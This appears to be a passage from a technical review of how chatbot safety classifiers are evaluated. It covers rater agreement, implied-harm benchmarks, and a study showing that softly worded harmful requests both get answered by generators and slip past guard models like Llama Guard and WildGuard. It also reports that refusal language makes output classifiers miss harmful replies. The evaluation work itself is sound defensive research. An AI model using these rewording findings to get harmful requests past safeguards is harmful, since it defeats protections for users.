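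A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works for any number of labellers.

Agreement on subtle harm is often low. In DiaSafety, three crowd workers labelled each case in three of the five categories, with a kappa of 0.37 overall and 0.24 for replies that ignored a health risk. Clinicians don't necessarily agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual acceptable minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. The disagreements were systematic because each psychiatrist applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy, so averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would not have resolved them.

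Narrower questions may help raters agree. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, and its raters follow a rubric of specific questions in a fixed order. Trained clinicians who used the rubric reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The two studies used different conversations and statistics, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap. When experts disagree because their philosophies differ, the developer has to choose a standard and write it into the definition.

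AI models are much cheaper labellers. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had four experts label 206 messages, chose the AI model that agreed with them most, and used it to label another 2,046. However, AI labels are least reliable on ambiguous cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human labellers on a range of texts. The models matched a third person about 89% of the time on texts where two people agreed, and 66% of the time where the two disagreed.

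A high overall agreement rate can hide this weakness. Mock and colleagues' AI judge matched the clinician majority on 91% of 612 decisions, but most of these were decisions that a safety rule did not apply to the conversation. On the 58 cases where the judge and the clinicians both rated the chatbot's handling, alpha was 0.66. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55, so their disagreement was also part of the problem.

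The direction of the errors also matters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested the VERA-MH rubric. In 61 of 1,350 comparisons (4.5%), an AI judge gave a milder rating to a reply that a clinician had called highly dangerous. The 1,350 include all the replies that clinicians considered safe, so 4.5% is not the judge's miss rate.

### Cases on which experts disagree

Disputed cases are often the subtle ones, so deleting them can inflate sensitivity, as it did with the antibody tests. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) studied AI tutors that give in to students' mistakes. Two AI judges disagreed on 530 replies. The researchers reviewed all of them and found that the tutor had failed in 520, so deleting the disputed replies would have removed hundreds of real failures.

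A better method is to keep every expert's vote, use the majority label for the main result, and report the disputed cases separately. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, follows most of this method. Its labellers were unanimous on 165 items, reached a majority on 67 and tied on 11. Reviewers then gave unresolved items a final label without overwriting the original votes. They dropped eight samples as too ambiguous and published the reasons. If a case is ambiguous only because the labellers lack information, the developer can often add the missing context instead of deleting the case.

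Using more labellers helps up to a point. *BabelSafe* (2026) includes replies written to fall close to the line between safe and unsafe, and ten people judged each one. Individuals matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, and the majority matched it 82.7% of the time. Where the majority did not match the label, either the label is wrong or the policy is unclear, so a developer can learn very little from a classifier's "errors" on those replies.

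### Two tests of harm without toxic words

Two recent studies used DiaSafety to test whether classifiers can find harm in polite or neutral replies. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) address the risk that chatbots gradually deepen a child's distress. They define implicit harm as emotional reinforcement that can escalate distress even without toxic language. Their method, GAUGE, uses the probabilities that the generator assigns to emotional words as it writes. It learns from DiaSafety which probability patterns accompany harmful replies, then compares new replies with those patterns.

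*AERIC* (2026) more broadly targets replies that stay polite or supportive while drifting towards harm, such as unsafe medical advice. Its classifier reads the generator's activations and combines three scores. One estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, another measures signs of safe support, and the third compares the reply with safe and unsafe replies to the same kind of prompt. The training examples mostly showed explicit harm, so the tests measure how well that training carries over to implied harm. The second test set, Harmful Advice, contains advice that can seem reasonable in detail but is unsafe overall.

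The table gives the AUROCs from both studies. Park and colleagues used only the parts of DiaSafety relevant to emotional and mental health, so their two figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Classifier | Study | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Park and colleagues | 0.59 | not tested |
| GAUGE | Park and colleagues | 0.67 | not tested |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | *AERIC* | 0.49 | 0.37 |
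| WildGuard | *AERIC* | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3Guard (streaming version) | *AERIC* | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| AERIC (best version for each test) | *AERIC* | 0.72 | 0.86 |

On DiaSafety, ShieldGemma did no better than chance, and even the best classifier gave a harmless reply a higher harm score than a harmful one more than a quarter of the time. ShieldGemma did poorly partly because its definition of harm differs from the dataset's. The researchers ran it with its four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate and sexual content. Bad advice may break none of them.

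Neither study shows that the new methods are ready for use, and neither reports sensitivity on DiaSafety at a low false-positive rate, so the share of harm that GAUGE or AERIC would catch in practice is unknown. DiaSafety's labels are also weak, since its annotators agreed least about ignored health risks, which are close to what GAUGE is meant to detect. Most of the dataset comes from Reddit and some replies come from chatbots of around 2021, so its replies may not resemble those of a current generator.

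GAUGE's other results also need careful interpretation. Its F1 on DiaSafety was 0.64, against 0.36 for Llama Guard. But about 45% of DiaSafety's replies are unsafe, and at that prevalence a classifier that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.62. HateBERT, an older classifier for abusive language, had an F1 of 0.63 even though its AUROC was only 0.51, which is about chance. On MinorBench, a set of 299 requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE missed 6% and Llama Guard missed 97%. MinorBench contains no harmless requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

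### Reporting by degree of subtlety

A single average over the whole test set would hide any difference in how well the classifier catches obvious and subtle harm. The developer should have people rate how obvious the aim of each case is, then report sensitivity for each level. Rewriting one request at several levels gives the cleanest comparison because the topic stays the same.

SEA-SafeguardBench shows why the other conditions need to stay the same. The area under the precision-recall curve was about 36 points lower for requests that depended on knowledge of local taboos than for requests with clear intent. But this measure depends on prevalence, and half of the clear requests were harmful, compared with 22% of the others, so even a random classifier's score would have fallen by about 28 points. The subtler requests were probably harder, but we can't tell how much harder from the 36-point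 drop.

Each level also needs enough cases for a precise estimate. If a classifier catches half of 50 subtle cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, and with 200 cases it is about seven. Measuring a low false-positive rate takes far more cases. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 250 harmless cases could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.2%, which on a large service could mean thousands of false alarms a day.

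### A checklist for someone else's test set

- Compare the definition of harm with the policy that the classifier will enforce. A miss means little if the policy allows the content.
- Read 30 harmful cases at random, without their context, and count how many are obvious from the wording.
- Find out where the cases came from, and whether a classifier helped to select them.
- Check that the labellers saw the same text as the classifier, including earlier messages.
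- Try to sort the cases by topic or tone alone. If this separates harmful from harmless, the look-alikes are too easy.
- For a classifier that reads replies, count the harmful replies to harmless requests.
- Look for a chance-corrected agreement figure on the subtle cases alone, and find out who the labellers were.
- Ask how many disputed cases the authors deleted, and how they scored those they kept.
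- Check that sensitivity and the false-positive rate come from the same threshold, and that the harmless cases behind the second figure include look-alikes.
- Count the subtle cases. With fewer than 100, the margin of error on sensitivity can exceed ten points either way.
- Find out whether the set was public before the classifier's training, since the classifier may have learned the answers.

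## Measuring sensitivity on the requests the generator would answer

Even a well-labelled test set mixes harmful requests the generator would refuse with ones it would answer. To separate them, an evaluator has to send the requests to the generator and read the replies. Karne did this for seven classifiers in September 2026, and a developer or auditor could use the same method.

### Sampling the generator

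Karne began with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks (Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongReject) and sent each one eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. A language model labelled every reply "complied", "refused" or "deflected". A deflected reply is on the subject but contains nothing the user could use. A request counts as answered if at least one of its eight replies was labelled "complied".

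Eight tries will not find every request that the generator might answer. If it answers a request with probability *q* on each try, the chance that it answers at least once in eight tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸. That is 57% when *q* is 10%, 34% when it is 5%, and 8% when it is 1%. Developers worried about users who keep retrying should sample each request more than eight times.

The quality of the judge probably matters more than the number of samples. A common shortcut is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count everything else as an answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used this shortcut and then checked it with an outside audit. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the phrase search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies,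 or refusals that used phrases not on the list. An evaluator who relied on the shortcut would count as classifier errors many missed requests that had not produced harmful replies.

Karne's judge seems to err in the other direction. Two people checked 300 of its labels and agreed with nearly all the refusals, but they often counted a response as compliance when the judge had labeled it a deflection. The true number of answered requests may therefore be higher than Karne reports.

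### Building the ladders

Karne turned each request into an explicitness ladder, a set of three versions with the same intent that differ only in how plainly they state it. The levels are implied, direct and blunt. The original request takes whichever level fits it, and a language model writes the other two.

Two judge models then scored each version's explicitness from 1 to 10 and checked that the intent was unchanged. Karne kept a ladder only if neighbouring levels were at least two points apart and both judges confirmed the intent. The average scores for the three levels were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1. One of the judges was the same model that wrote most of the versions, so the human checks described below are stronger evidence than its judgments.

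The process lost 67 of the 714 requests that Karne started with. The rewriting model refused 29 of those 67, mostly about biology, so the results are less informative about biological weapons than about other subjects.

Finally, Karne set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat and used that threshold for all three levels. Sensitivity can then be calculated separately for answered and refused requests.

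### Results for the text classifiers

Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests (9.3%) in their original wording. The next table shows how often it answered at each level of the ladder, and the share of all 647 requests that each text classifier flagged.

| | Implied | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests Gemma answered | 340 (53%) | 71 (11%) | 12 (2%) |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
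| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

As requests are worded more softly, the generator answers more of them and every classifier flags fewer. Among the implied requests that Gemma answered, Llama Guard 3 caught 4% and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 55%, but a buyer who tested only blunt requests would rank Llama Guard 3 well ahead.

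The next table covers the implied level only. Its last three rows are for classifiers that read Gemma's activations.

| Classifier | AUROC | Sensitivity, refused requests | Sensitivity, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
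| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

AUROC is a poor guide to sensitivity on answered requests, shown in the last column. The attention probe has the second-highest AUROC and the highest sensitivity on refused requests, but ranks fifth of seven on answered ones. One reason is that AUROC covers all 647 requests, including the 307 that Gemma refused.

Qwen3Guard caught twice as large a share of the requests Gemma refused as of those Gemma answered, even though the harm in all of them was implied. So the two models' errors were not independent within this kind of harm, as the worked example about the remaining harm had assumed they would be. A developer who multiplied the two error rates would underestimate how much harm gets past both.

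The gpt-oss-safeguard figures are less stable than the others. Its scores cluster so close to 1 that the 1% threshold falls within a hundred-millionth of the maximum, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs. At the implied level, the classifier's sensitivity was similar on refused and answered requests, but at the direct level it caught 78% of refused requests and 39% of answered ones.

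### How far the numbers carry over

Sensitivity on answered requests can change with the generator. When Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the number of implied requests answered rose from 340 to 482. The classifiers' scores stayed the same, but the generator now answered more of the requests they missed. Llama Guard 3 still caught 3.4 times as large a share of refused implied requests as of answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught equal shares of both.

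A filter makes a much bigger difference when the generator's own refusals are weak. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes tests of an input filter built on Jev, a hosted model that gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The generator alone answered 527 of 720 prompts labelled harmful (73.2%). With the filter in place, it answered 17 (2.4%). Most of the prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of largely blunt requests, so a filter that caught only overt harm could still greatly reduce the number answered.

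The number of misses also depends on the harmless messages used for calibration. Karne repeated the calibration on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. The thresholds that had flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the new messages, so Karne had to make them stricter to get back to 1%. Among 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, WildGuard's misses then rose from 177 to 258, and Qwen3Guard's from 245 to 330. A developer should therefore calibrate on harmless traffic from the service that the classifier will protect.

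Looser thresholds reduced the misses, but even at a 10% false-positive rate, every classifier caught a larger share of refused implied requests than of answered ones. WildGuard had the smallest gap, with 39 misses out of 344, but few services could tolerate flagging one harmless message in ten.

Evaluators also need to plan their sample size. Gemma answered only 12 blunt requests, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity at that level. If a generator answers 9.3% of a benchmark's requests, as Gemma did with the original wording, an evaluator needs about 1,080 harmful requests to get 100 answered ones.

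### Reading the generator's activations

Karne tested three ways of detecting harm from a generator's activations, which may reflect what the user wants even when the words do not show it. The methods were a linear probe, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the implied level, they caught about two-thirds of the requests that Gemma refused and less than a quarter of those it answered.

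Mishra and colleagues help explain this with a larger test. They tested 38 kinds of activation reader on 15 open models, using 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, all reworded so that the harmful ones looked harmless and the harmless ones looked harmful. They compared each reader with the model's own refusals, setting the reader's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had wrongly refused. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

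Latent Guard's results depended on which token it read. At the end of the user's instruction, its score was largely independent of whether the model refused, but it caught only 23% of the harmful prompts. At the last token before the reply, it caught 44%. The model's response is largely determined by then, and the score follows whether the model refuses. There, Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those labelled as answered.

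That 18% is hard to interpret because the labels came from the phrase search, which counted many harmless replies as answers. But Mishra and colleagues also computed Latent Guard's score one layer at a time, and found no layer at either position where the score was both independent of the refusal decision and better at catching harm than refusal itself. A probe that mainly detects whether the generator will refuse can do little to catch harmful requests that the generator will answer.

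### Why a second classifier adds so little

Developers often run several classifiers and block a request if any of them flags it. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. With both thresholds left at 1%, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

Much of that improvement came from allowing more false alarms. The pair flagged 1.8% of harmless messages, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 when Karne loosened its threshold to match that false-alarm rate.

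Keeping the pair's combined false alarm rate at 1% requires a stricter threshold for each classifier. If their false alarms never overlap, for example, each is limited to a rate of 0.5%. Under the 1% combined limit, the same pair missed 163 requests, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard did alone. All seven classifiers together missed 184.

Karne attributes this to a blind spot that the classifiers share, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. But the overlap was small for the best pair. If its two classifiers' misses had been unrelated, it would have missed 149 requests instead of 163, which is still hardly better than 153. The main problem was the stricter thresholds. Adding a second classifier uses up part of the false-alarm budget, so it helps only if the second classifier catches enough harmful requests to make up for that, and none of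 these was good enough on implied requests to do so.

Combining two classifiers' scores can work better than blocking every request that either one flags. When Karne averaged the rankings from WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, the pair missed 133 requests at a 1% false-positive rate. It was the only pair that beat the best single classifier this way.

Evidence from deliberate attacks is similar. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that defences against jailbreaks did not fail independently, and that much of the overlap reflected how easy each harmful behaviour was to elicit in the first place. Estimates based on testing each defence separately also overstated the safety of the combined system. Anyone stacking classifiers should test the whole stack at its combined false-positive rate.

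### Bluntness as a sign of harm

Karne attributes this to the generator and classifier both treating blunt wording as evidence of harm. Soft wording makes the generator more likely to answer a request and the classifier less likely to flag it, so they fail on the same requests.

To test this inside Gemma, Karne subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gave a direction in activation space, and the further a request lies along it, the more strongly Gemma represents it as harmful. Karne measured positions along this direction in standard deviations of the harmless messages. Across the 344 requests, the softer version that Gemma answered was an average of 3.8 standard deviations lower than the blunt version.

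At the implied level, the reading averaged 3.1 for refused requests and 1.2 for answered ones. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was 2.1, so Latent Guard, which uses the same reading, is bound to miss many of the requests that Gemma answers.

These are correlations, so Karne also intervened directly in Qwen3Guard. In this steering test, Karne used half of the requests to find how the classifier's activations change, on average, between the implied and blunt versions. Karne then added that change to the activations for implied requests in the other half, without altering their text:

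h′ = h + α · s · e

Here h is the original list of activations, e is the direction of the average change from implied to blunt, s is the average size of the change, and α sets the strength of the push. At α = 1, the push is as large as the average change. The table gives the share of answered implied requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

| Strength of push (α) | Implied-to-blunt direction | Same direction, harm component removed | Direction learned from harmless requests | Random direction |
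|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

Karne learned the direction in the fourth column from 450 harmless WildChat prompts rewritten at the same three levels, so it contains differences in bluntness but no harmful content. At full strength, it still made the classifier flag nearly everything. The third column supports this, because the push kept much of its effect after Karne removed the part along Qwen3Guard's own harm direction.

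This is good evidence that bluntness can change Qwen3Guard's verdict, but it does not prove that bluntness explains most misses in normal use. Karne steered only one classifier and used only one method of finding directions. Removing a single harm direction may also leave other information about harm in the classifier. Karne reports the effect only on harmful requests, so we can't tell from this test how many harmless requests the classifier would flag after the same push. Karne's fine-tuning results, covered in a later section, are a more practical test of the explanation.

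### A generator that cannot refuse

In Karne's chat tests, wording affects both whether the generator answers and whether the classifier flags the request. The robot study introduced earlier, *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, removes the first effect because its robot-control models turn instructions into movements and have no way to refuse. If the classifier misses an instruction and the robot is able to do the task, the robot does it.

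Karne and Balaji used five tasks in a simulated kitchen. They kept 51 harmful reasons for performing the tasks, each written at the three levels and paired with a harmless control of similar length. The robot model π0.5 completed 95.4% of runs when the reason implied harm and 97.1% when it was harmless. The text classifiers flagged nearly every blunt instruction but at most 6% of those that implied harm, so the robot completed the task without being flagged in between 87% and 95% of the implied-harm runs.

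A second robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the harmful requests, but it also failed every time the reason was harmless. It completed 19 of 20 runs when the instruction contained only the task, so the extra sentence giving the reason, rather than the harm, seems to have caused the failures.

Human annotators, who did not know which level they were reading, recognised harmful intent in 82% of the implied instructions. They also saw it in 10% of the harmless controls, whereas the classifiers flagged none. Comparing 82% with 6% exaggerates the gap, because the annotators had a much higher false-positive rate.

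The original thresholds came from chat messages, which look very different from robot instructions, so Karne and Balaji made the comparison fairer by resetting them using 71 harmless robot instructions from another dataset. When they allowed one or two false alarms among the 71, the classifiers still missed between 50% and 90% of implied-harm runs, depending on the classifier and the exact threshold. When they allowed seven, or about 10%, the classifiers missed between 13% and 62%.

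The 13% figure was WildGuard's. At that threshold it flagged five of the 51 harmless controls, about the human false-positive rate, and missed no larger a share of implied harm than the annotators did. Its scores evidently contain useful information about implied harm, but too many harmless instructions have similar scores for the classifier to use that information at a low false-positive rate.

All these recalibrated figures are rough. The strictest threshold depends on the single highest-scoring harmless instruction out of 71, and for Qwen3Guard the 95% interval for the share of runs that got through was 44% to 98%. The harmful and harmless instructions also differed in vocabulary. A simple word-counting classifier trained on these instructions separated the implied ones from the controls with an AUROC of 0.97, so a deployment with more varied language could be harder.

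### Whether the implied requests are really harmful

Karne graded each answer against the original request instead of the softened version, to test whether implied requests are simply milder ones that Gemma might be right to answer and the classifiers right to let pass. Gemma answered 344 requests only in softer wording, and for 297 of them (86%), two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer. Human annotators were stricter. One rated all 198 answers they reviewed as harmful, and the other rated 194 of 200 as harmful.

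Another possibility is that the generator answers requests on milder subjects and the classifiers flag those on more serious ones. Karne sorted the implied requests into eight categories, such as fraud and violence. In every category, the four text classifiers, pooled together, caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. This makes subject matter an unlikely explanation, although requests within a category can still differ in severity.

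Ambiguity is harder to rule out as an explanation for the misses. Karne's annotators confirmed that the three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of the ladders they checked, but they saw all three side by side, and they saw the original request when they rated the answers. A classifier sees only the implied version, which may rely on a fictional setting or innocent pretext that honest users also use. Some of the misses may therefore be reasonable decisions given the prompt alone.

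The robot study handled this better because its annotators judged each instruction separately. Anyone who repeats Karne's test on a chatbot should likewise show annotators only the implied version of each request, then report sensitivity on the requests whose aim they recognise. Low sensitivity on those requests would be much harder to excuse, because people could recognise the aim from the implied version alone.

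Another weakness of the ladders is that the blunt versions could mention that an act is illegal or that the user wants to get away with it, so they may give the classifier more evidence as well as plainer language. The direct versions avoid such statements, so comparing them with the implied versions is cleaner. Most of the effect occurs between these two versions. For 284 of the 344 requests, Gemma answered the implied version and refused the other two. Human annotators also picked out the implied version easily but often disagreed with the intended order of the other two.

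### Synthetic requests and single messages

Only 14 of the 647 original requests were worded at the implied level, so a language model wrote almost all the implied versions. People with harmful aims may phrase their requests differently. Gemma answered 53% of the implied requests, but that figure does not measure how common such requests are in real traffic.

Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond Karne's rewrites. *GLiGuard* gives examples of one classifier's misses on existing benchmarks, such as indirect phrasing, elaborate fictional narratives and requests for misinformation that look like ordinary writing tasks, but it does not report how common each type was. Mishra and colleagues used rewordings from two other research teams, including persuasive arguments, slang and jailbreak wrappers. At the models' own median false-positive rate of 4.5%, Llama Guard 3 caught about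 40% of the harmful rewordings. These requests were also largely artificial, but did not come from Karne's rewriting model.

Karne's requests are all single messages in English, so they cannot be used to measure how well a classifier that reads whole conversations would do on answered requests.

### Evidence from classifiers that read replies

The text classifiers in Karne's tests read only the request. An output classifier could do better, since a reply with dangerous instructions may be explicit even when the request was vague.

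*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives the strongest support for this idea. Its dataset has 41,944 exchanges from seven small open models, and at least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful reply from any of the models. Classifiers trained on these exchanges had an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.885 when given the reply, but only 0.05 to 0.51 when given just the prompt. With only the first third of the reply, they reached about 85 to 95% of their score on the full reply.

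Much of this advantage comes from telling refusals apart from answers, which is impossible from the prompt alone. Karne's narrower question is whether the classifier detects harm once the generator has answered. Results on harmful replies are less encouraging.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report tests of their company's output classifier. On WildGuardTest, a standard benchmark, it missed 30% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless ones. Its F1 score on those replies was 71.9%, compared with 95.9% for the company's input classifier on the same benchmark's prompts, although the two tasks have different labels.

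An early version of this classifier had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of replies to the same prompt, in which one reply turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. The likely cause was its training data, where 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could usually predict the label without using the rest of the reply. More training on matched pairs improved it, but the test shows that an output classifier can have the same weaknesses as an input classifier.

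Output classifiers can also mistake the style of a reply for its content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) found that several widely used classifiers often changed their verdict on a harmful reply from harmful to harmless when it also contained refusal language. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "harmless". Even without added refusal language, the classifiers with full results in the paper missed roughly a quarter to a third of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest.

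Classifiers can also miss subtle harm in the reply. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) examines replies that agree to help with a harmful request but contain nothing explicitly harmful. Two classifiers trained to detect harmful content caught these replies about 12 percentage points less often than the violations they had learned to detect.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran four classifiers on cases about regulatory rules, presenting each case both as a request and as a reply. All four did better on the replies, and WildGuard's AUROC rose from 0.785 to 0.875. But the underlying scenario was the same in both modes, so the gain may reflect how developers trained the classifiers more than what a real reply would reveal. Breaches of data-protection law also differ greatly from harmful chatbot requests.

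None of these results gives the sensitivity of an output classifier on harmful answers to implied requests. Karne's materials make that test fairly easy to run, because the ladders and labels are public, the generated replies are available on request, and anyone with enough computing power can sample Gemma again. An evaluator would need people to confirm which replies are harmful, and would then set each output classifier's threshold on harmless replies and report the share of harmful replies it catches at each level of the ladder.

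## Reading published scores that pair high specificity with many misses

Few buyers will run a test like Karne's before choosing a classifier. Most will compare published scores, but a classifier can have a specificity of 99.9% and still miss more than half the harm in a test.

### How misses drop out of the usual measures

Specificity is calculated only from the harmless cases, so misses cannot lower it. Precision is calculated only from the flagged cases, so it doesn't count misses either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) notes when it defines its measures that high precision does not imply that a classifier found most of the real risks. If a classifier flags one message in a million and is right about it, its specificity and precision are both 100%, no matter how many harmful messages it missed.

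Accuracy does include misses, but it weights them by prevalence (π):

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

If 2% of messages are harmful, a fall in sensitivity from 100% to zero lowers accuracy by only two percentage points.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Hu tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 examples from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Two models had similar accuracy, 84.7% for gpt-4.1-mini and 82.7% for Gemma-2-9B, but their errors differed. Gemma-2-9B missed 7.5% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged 27.2% of the harmless ones, while gpt-4.1-mini missed 24.9% and wrongly flagged 5.7%. If only 1% of the examples were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 94% for gpt-4.1-mini and 73% for Gemma-2-9B, even though gpt-4.1-mini's miss rate would still be more than three times as high.

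F1 does better, because misses lower it directly, but false alarms lower it too. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks classifiers by average F1, then reports sensitivity and specificity separately because F1 does not show where the errors fall. (Artificial Analysis ran this comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers in it.)

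### Verily's filter and OpenAI's endpoint

Verily, a health technology company, built a filter to detect mental health crises in messages to chatbots. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared this filter with OpenAI's moderation endpoint and NVIDIA's NeMo classifier on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half described a crisis, such as abuse, psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and half were ordinary health messages.

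| | OpenAI | Verily | NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises missed, out of 900 | 523 | 9 | 217 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 1 | 7 | 220 |
| Sensitivity | 0.419 | 0.990 | 0.759 |
| Specificity | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.756 |

Crises would make up far less than half of a real service's messages. The next table applies the first two classifiers' rates to 100,000 messages, of which 2% are crises, and adds a filter that never flags anything.

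| | OpenAI | Verily | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 838 | 1,980 | 0 |
| Crises missed | 1,162 | 20 | 2,000 |
| False alarms | 98 | 784 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.895 | 0.716 | undefined |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.2% | 98.0% |

OpenAI's endpoint has higher specificity and precision than Verily's filter, and its accuracy is half a point lower. But it misses 58 times as many crises, and its accuracy is less than a point above that of a filter that flags nothing. Switching to Verily's filter would add 686 false alarms and catch 1,142 more crises, which is a very good trade for most health services.

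The endpoint's lead in precision is also uncertain, because it depends on one false alarm from the endpoint against seven from the filter. Nelson and colleagues give 95% intervals for precision at this prevalence of 0.717 to 0.989 for the endpoint and 0.576 to 0.822 for their own filter, and these overlap. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in specificity was not.

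### What the endpoint missed

Subtle wording does not explain most of the 523 misses. Nelson and colleagues classed 91.1% of the crisis messages as explicit, such as "I want to kill myself", and only 8.9%, or about 80 messages, as ambiguous. Even if the endpoint missed all 80 ambiguous messages, at least 443 of its misses were explicit ones, so it caught at most 46% of the explicit messages.

Results by type of crisis suggest that the main problem was coverage. The middle column shows how far Nelson and colleagues judged each type to overlap with what the endpoint is meant to detect.

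| Type of crisis | Overlap with the endpoint's purpose | Endpoint's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Violence towards others | direct | 92% |
| Self-harm | direct | 70% |
| Suicide | direct | 68% |
| Abuse | partial | 49% |
| Substance misuse | partial | 35% |
| Eating disorders | partial | 27% |
| Psychosis | none | 21% |
| Neglect | none | 10% |

OpenAI lists no category for neglect or psychosis. A message from someone who says nobody has fed them for two days breaks no content policy, so the endpoint isn't meant to flag it. The 27% for eating disorders is harder to excuse, because OpenAI explicitly includes them in its definitions of self-harm.

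A message that describes two kinds of crisis counts under both, so the misses by type add up to 543. Of these, 205 involved neglect or psychosis, 248 fell in the three partly covered types, and only 90 were in the three types that the endpoint directly covers. A health service still needs to catch the other 453, but for that it needs a classifier with a broader policy, because training on more indirect language would not be enough.

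In the published table, the false-positive and false-negative columns are swapped in the rows for individual crisis types, for both OpenAI and NVIDIA. The endpoint's 22.5% precision for suicide is also misleading, because Nelson and colleagues compared the endpoint's overall flag with one crisis type at a time. A correct flag on a threat of violence therefore counts as a false alarm in the suicide row.

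### How far to trust the comparison

Verily paid for the study, designed the test and employed both clinicians who labelled the messages. The test and the filter also use the same eight types of crisis, which gives Verily's filter an advantage over classifiers built for other policies.

*Beyond the Flag* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. One psychiatrist graded 516 posts for suicide risk, and commercial moderation services matched those grades poorly, with an average F1 of 0.395 across the levels of risk. A language model with clinical instructions did much better, but the psychiatrist had also written the grading rubric and the instructions. Some of the model's advantage may therefore reflect agreement with that psychiatrist.

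Verily's test was also easy. Its two clinicians agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.99), far more than other researchers have found on subtle harm. The harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and laboratory results, so few of them would resemble a crisis.

Nelson and colleagues ran a second test on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, after clinicians had corrected 55 of the labels. Half the messages were crises. The endpoint's sensitivity was 0.882, more than double its figure on Verily's messages. Its specificity fell to 0.899, and that of Verily's filter fell to 0.859. At 2% prevalence, the projection for 100,000 messages changes completely:

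| | OpenAI | Verily |
|---|---|---|
| Crises missed | 236 | 36 |
| False alarms | 9,898 | 13,818 |
| Precision | 0.151 | 0.124 |

Verily's filter still misses far fewer crises, but about seven in eight of its flags are now wrong. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend it as a screener, with people reviewing what it flags.

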